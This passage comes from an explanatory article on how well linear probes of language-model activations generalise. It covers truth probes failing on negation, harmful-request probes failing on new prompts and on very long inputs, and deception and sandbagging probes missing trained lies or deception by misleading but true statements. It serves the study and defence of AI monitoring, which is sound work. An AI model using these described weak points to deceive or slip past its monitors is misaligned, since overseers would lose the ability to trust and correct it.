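| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The probes therefore did respond to negation, but not in the way needed to tell true statements from false ones.

The last column looks especially bad because these probes had also trained on the original versions of the test sentences. But for the test on scientific facts, the training data contained only 550 negated sentences among more than 16,000 others, so this was a weak test of whether varied training data would help.

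Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that more data could solve the problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which rules out disputed questions. Among the statements that remain, "true" almost always coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online", so a probe for either of these would score just as well.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

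$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann got the loss close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one.

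Consistency can't single out truth even in principle. A probe could give $x^+$ the probability that the statement is true and commonly believed, and $x^-$ the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, and these would also add up to 1.

### Two directions for truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used more varied sets of true and false statements and combined probes with plots and edits. It concluded that sufficiently large language models do represent truth linearly, and that the mean difference identifies the truth direction better than other linear probes, mainly as measured by the effect of edits. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the mean difference was a worse detector than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about as good in larger models.

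In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to fix the failure on negated sentences. One of them wrote in a comment on *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs*, a post about a similar classifier, that the failure occurs because true and false negated statements separate along a different direction from true and false statements without a negation.

A small model shows how this could produce accuracy below 50%. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for a statement without a negation and $-1$ for a negated one. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is

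$$h = \tau\, g + \tau n\, q,$$

where $g$ is a general truth direction and $q$ is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. With $g = (1,0)$ and $q = (0,2)$, we get:

| Statement | Activation | Score along $(1,2)$ | Score along $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | $(1,2)$ | 5 | 1 |
| False, no negation | $(-1,-2)$ | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | $(1,-2)$ | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | $(-1,2)$ | 3 | −1 |

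A probe trained only on statements without a negation learns $(1,2)$, the direction that separates true from false most widely in that data, and gets every negated statement wrong. The direction for a black disc in the Othello network had the same problem, because it reversed after every move. If the training data contain equal numbers of statements with and without a negation, the contributions of $q$ cancel in the mean difference, which then points along $(1,0)$.

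*Truth is Universal* reports a two-dimensional truth subspace of this kind in models from the Gemma and LLaMA families. A classifier based on it correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies. This answers the objection about negation but not the one about commonly believed statements, since the researchers still had to know which statements were true.

### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold fails

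Azaria and Mitchell applied their probes to 245 statements that OPT had generated. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64%, because the probes classified about 70% of the statements as true when only 49% were. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5. Accuracy on the remaining statements was 71%.

New data can move all of a probe's scores together. Suppose a change of style adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. A linear probe's score becomes

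$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta,$$

so every score moves by the same amount. If the positives scored 3 and 2 and the negatives scored −1 and −2, a threshold of 0 was perfect. If the new style lowers every score by 4, the positives score −1 and −2 and the negatives −5 and −6. The AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold misses every positive. A threshold of −3 would work perfectly.

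Stretching the scores also leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking fails when the scores of positives and negatives shift differently on the new data, and then no threshold can fix the probe. Negation causes this in the example above.

Bajwa and Poesio compare probes by AUROC partly because thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. But a probe can have a high AUROC on each dataset and a lower one on a mixture of them. Suppose a probe scores one positive and one negative example at 2 and −1 on familiar data, and at −2 and −5 on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC is 1 on each dataset but 0.75 on the two combined, because the unfamiliar positive scores below the familiar negative. A monitor that receives both kinds of text would need a separate threshold for each.

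### Wording, specialty and source

Moving a probe to another dataset usually changes several things at once, so a failure is hard to explain. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated three of these changes. They took 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and internet slang.

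They then asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the last token of the question. They trained these probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, and the average AUROC on the textbook versions of the other 100 was 0.775. To test whether probes work across specialties, they trained separate probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others.

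| What changed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialty | −0.031 |
| Writing style | −0.095 |
| Source, to MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Source, to MedMCQA | −0.21 |

Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.061. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes kept an AUROC of about 0.7 in the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 in the two smaller ones.

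The order in the table depends partly on how the researchers chose layers. For each style, they reported the layer that did best on the test data, while for new sources they used a layer already chosen on MedQA. With other ways of choosing the layer, the drop from a change of style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, so changing the style may reduce performance as much as moving to MMLU-medical.

The drop on MedMCQA was larger under every rule. The AUROC there was only 0.52 to 0.60, so the probes' rankings were little better than chance. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format, which barely changed the AUROC (0.559, compared with 0.561). They also calculated that the effects of style and specialty together were too small to explain the drop. Having ruled these out, they suspect the cause is MedMCQA's wrong answers, which may be more tempting. If so, the probes had partly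 learned what wrong answers look like in one exam.

Even where the probes' ranking stayed mostly accurate, the best threshold varied with the style, from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model. The probes also tended to reject correct sentences that contained a negation, a problem Levinstein and Herrmann had reported three years earlier. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing whether the two-dimensional truth subspace would fix this.

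Probes for language proficiency also did worse when the source of the data changed. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on embeddings from seven models to predict each writer's level. They scored the predictions against human ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors most.

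The probes' average score was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same collections, and 0.379 when the researchers left the test collection out of training. That is a drop of about 35%, although the paper reports 37.9%. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage over it. Neither larger models nor nonlinear probes reliably prevented the loss.

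Probes could use the collection an essay came from as a shortcut to its level. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays were at two neighbouring levels, so a probe could predict the level fairly well just by recognising Italian. Leaving out a collection removes this shortcut, but it also changes the topics, the raters and often the language, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the probe's score. It also can't distinguish a probe that ranks essays wrongly from one that ranks them correctly but places each one a level too low, because both would score worse.

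### New models and new prompts

Developers often replace their models, and retraining every probe takes work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests could be reused. The training data were the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs.

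The mean difference between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Only changes along the probe's direction can affect its score. Even if the whole rotation had affected the score, a 30-degree rotation would have preserved 87% of the separation between the classes in a simple model, since $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$.

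Changing the prompts lowered the probes' performance much more than changing the model. On the base models, AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84 when the prompts came from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench, so in one model the probe barely beat it on OR-Bench. Tsatsos notes that this partly reproduces a result by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), who found that word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious prompts and that both failed on new data.

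At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, this false alarm rate rose to between 38% and 68%, even though AUROC stayed stable.

Choosing the threshold on XSTest didn't help. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. If harmful prompts' scores are normally distributed with the same spread on both datasets, a fall from 90% to 22% means their average score was about two standard deviations lower on OR-Bench. The ranking of prompts also got worse.

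### Deception in new situations

A probe can fail to rank examples correctly even when the activations contain the information needed to do so. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). The probes did well on one of the insider-trading datasets (AUROC 0.874) but not on the other two datasets.

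Yoo and Skapars suspected that the probes relied on features specific to role-playing. They described the activations by their first 100 principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then looked for a subset of components on which a probe trained on role-playing would work elsewhere. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder datasets:

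| Training data and components | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Test dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row comes from a greedy search that repeatedly added whichever component most improved the result on labelled examples of the new situation. It needed only about 15 components, and the probe's weights still came from role-playing alone. This shows that a good subset exists, but finding it this way requires labels from the new situation.

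The method in the second row needs no such labels. A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. Keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance, or those the original probe weighted most heavily, worked much worse. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

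How a model came to lie may matter as much to a lie detector as the setting in which it lies. *Did You Lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt told them to. Good results on prompted lies, which are the easiest to collect, may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector catches the lies that developers worry about most.

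Models can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would classify such statements as true, so detecting this kind of deception would require training the probe on a different label rather than on better data about truth.

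### Short training texts and very long inputs

Length alone can defeat a probe. Google DeepMind researchers describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training inputs were short, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may sit before or after several large code repositories. The table gives error rates in percent:

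| Probe | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token input are harmful, raising each of their scores by 90 raises the average by only 0.01. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens together get only 10% of the total weight, compared with 99% in an input of 1,000 tokens.

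Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution, but a longer text has more chances to produce one high score by accident. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

The researchers solved this by taking attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and using the highest one. A harmful request can fill a window, so the rest of the input doesn't dilute it, and one odd token has less influence than it would if the probe used the maximum over single tokens. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

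These error rates use thresholds chosen on short inputs, so they don't show how much of the failure came from how the probes ranked attacks against ordinary inputs. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks but raised no false alarms on long ordinary inputs, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. The maximum probe had an 82% false alarm rate, so a higher threshold might have helped.

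The best results came from combining a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear requests, and Flash classified the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request.

### When a correlated signal is good enough

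A probe that detects alarming language can still be a useful filter for harmful requests. Suppose that out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful, 50,000 are harmless but sound alarming, and the rest are ordinary. A probe that flags 70%, 35% and 1% of these groups, rates within the ranges Tsatsos found, would flag 700 harmful requests, 17,500 harmless but alarming ones and about 9,500 ordinary ones.

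Only 2.5% of the flagged requests are harmful, so blocking them all would be unacceptable. But if a slower and better classifier checks the flagged requests, it has only 1/36 as many to check, and they include 70% of the harmful ones. The correlated signal is good enough for this use because the classifier can catch the false alarms. The 300 harmful requests that the probe missed don't reach the classifier, and they are probably the ones without alarming language.

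When harmful requests are rare, engineers can also reset the threshold for a new source of traffic without labelling any of it, for example by choosing the score that only 1% of recent requests exceed. This controls the number of alarms, but engineers still need labelled examples of harmful requests from the new source to estimate how many the probe misses.

A probe that detects something merely correlated with the target concept is not good enough when the cases that matter are the ones where the correlation fails. For example, a probe that detects popular beliefs can't show whether a model internally represents a popular belief as false. Nor can a hospital catch plausible mistakes with a probe that detects only the obvious wrong answers on a particular exam. If such cases are rare in a large test set, the average score will hardly reveal the problem.

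Researchers can look for the problem by collecting examples where either the concept or the suspected signal is present without the other. Bajwa and Poesio did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim. In 29% of their negative examples, the user was right and the model honestly agreed, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them. For truth, the hardest examples to collect are true statements that almost nobody believes, because the researchers must know that they are true.
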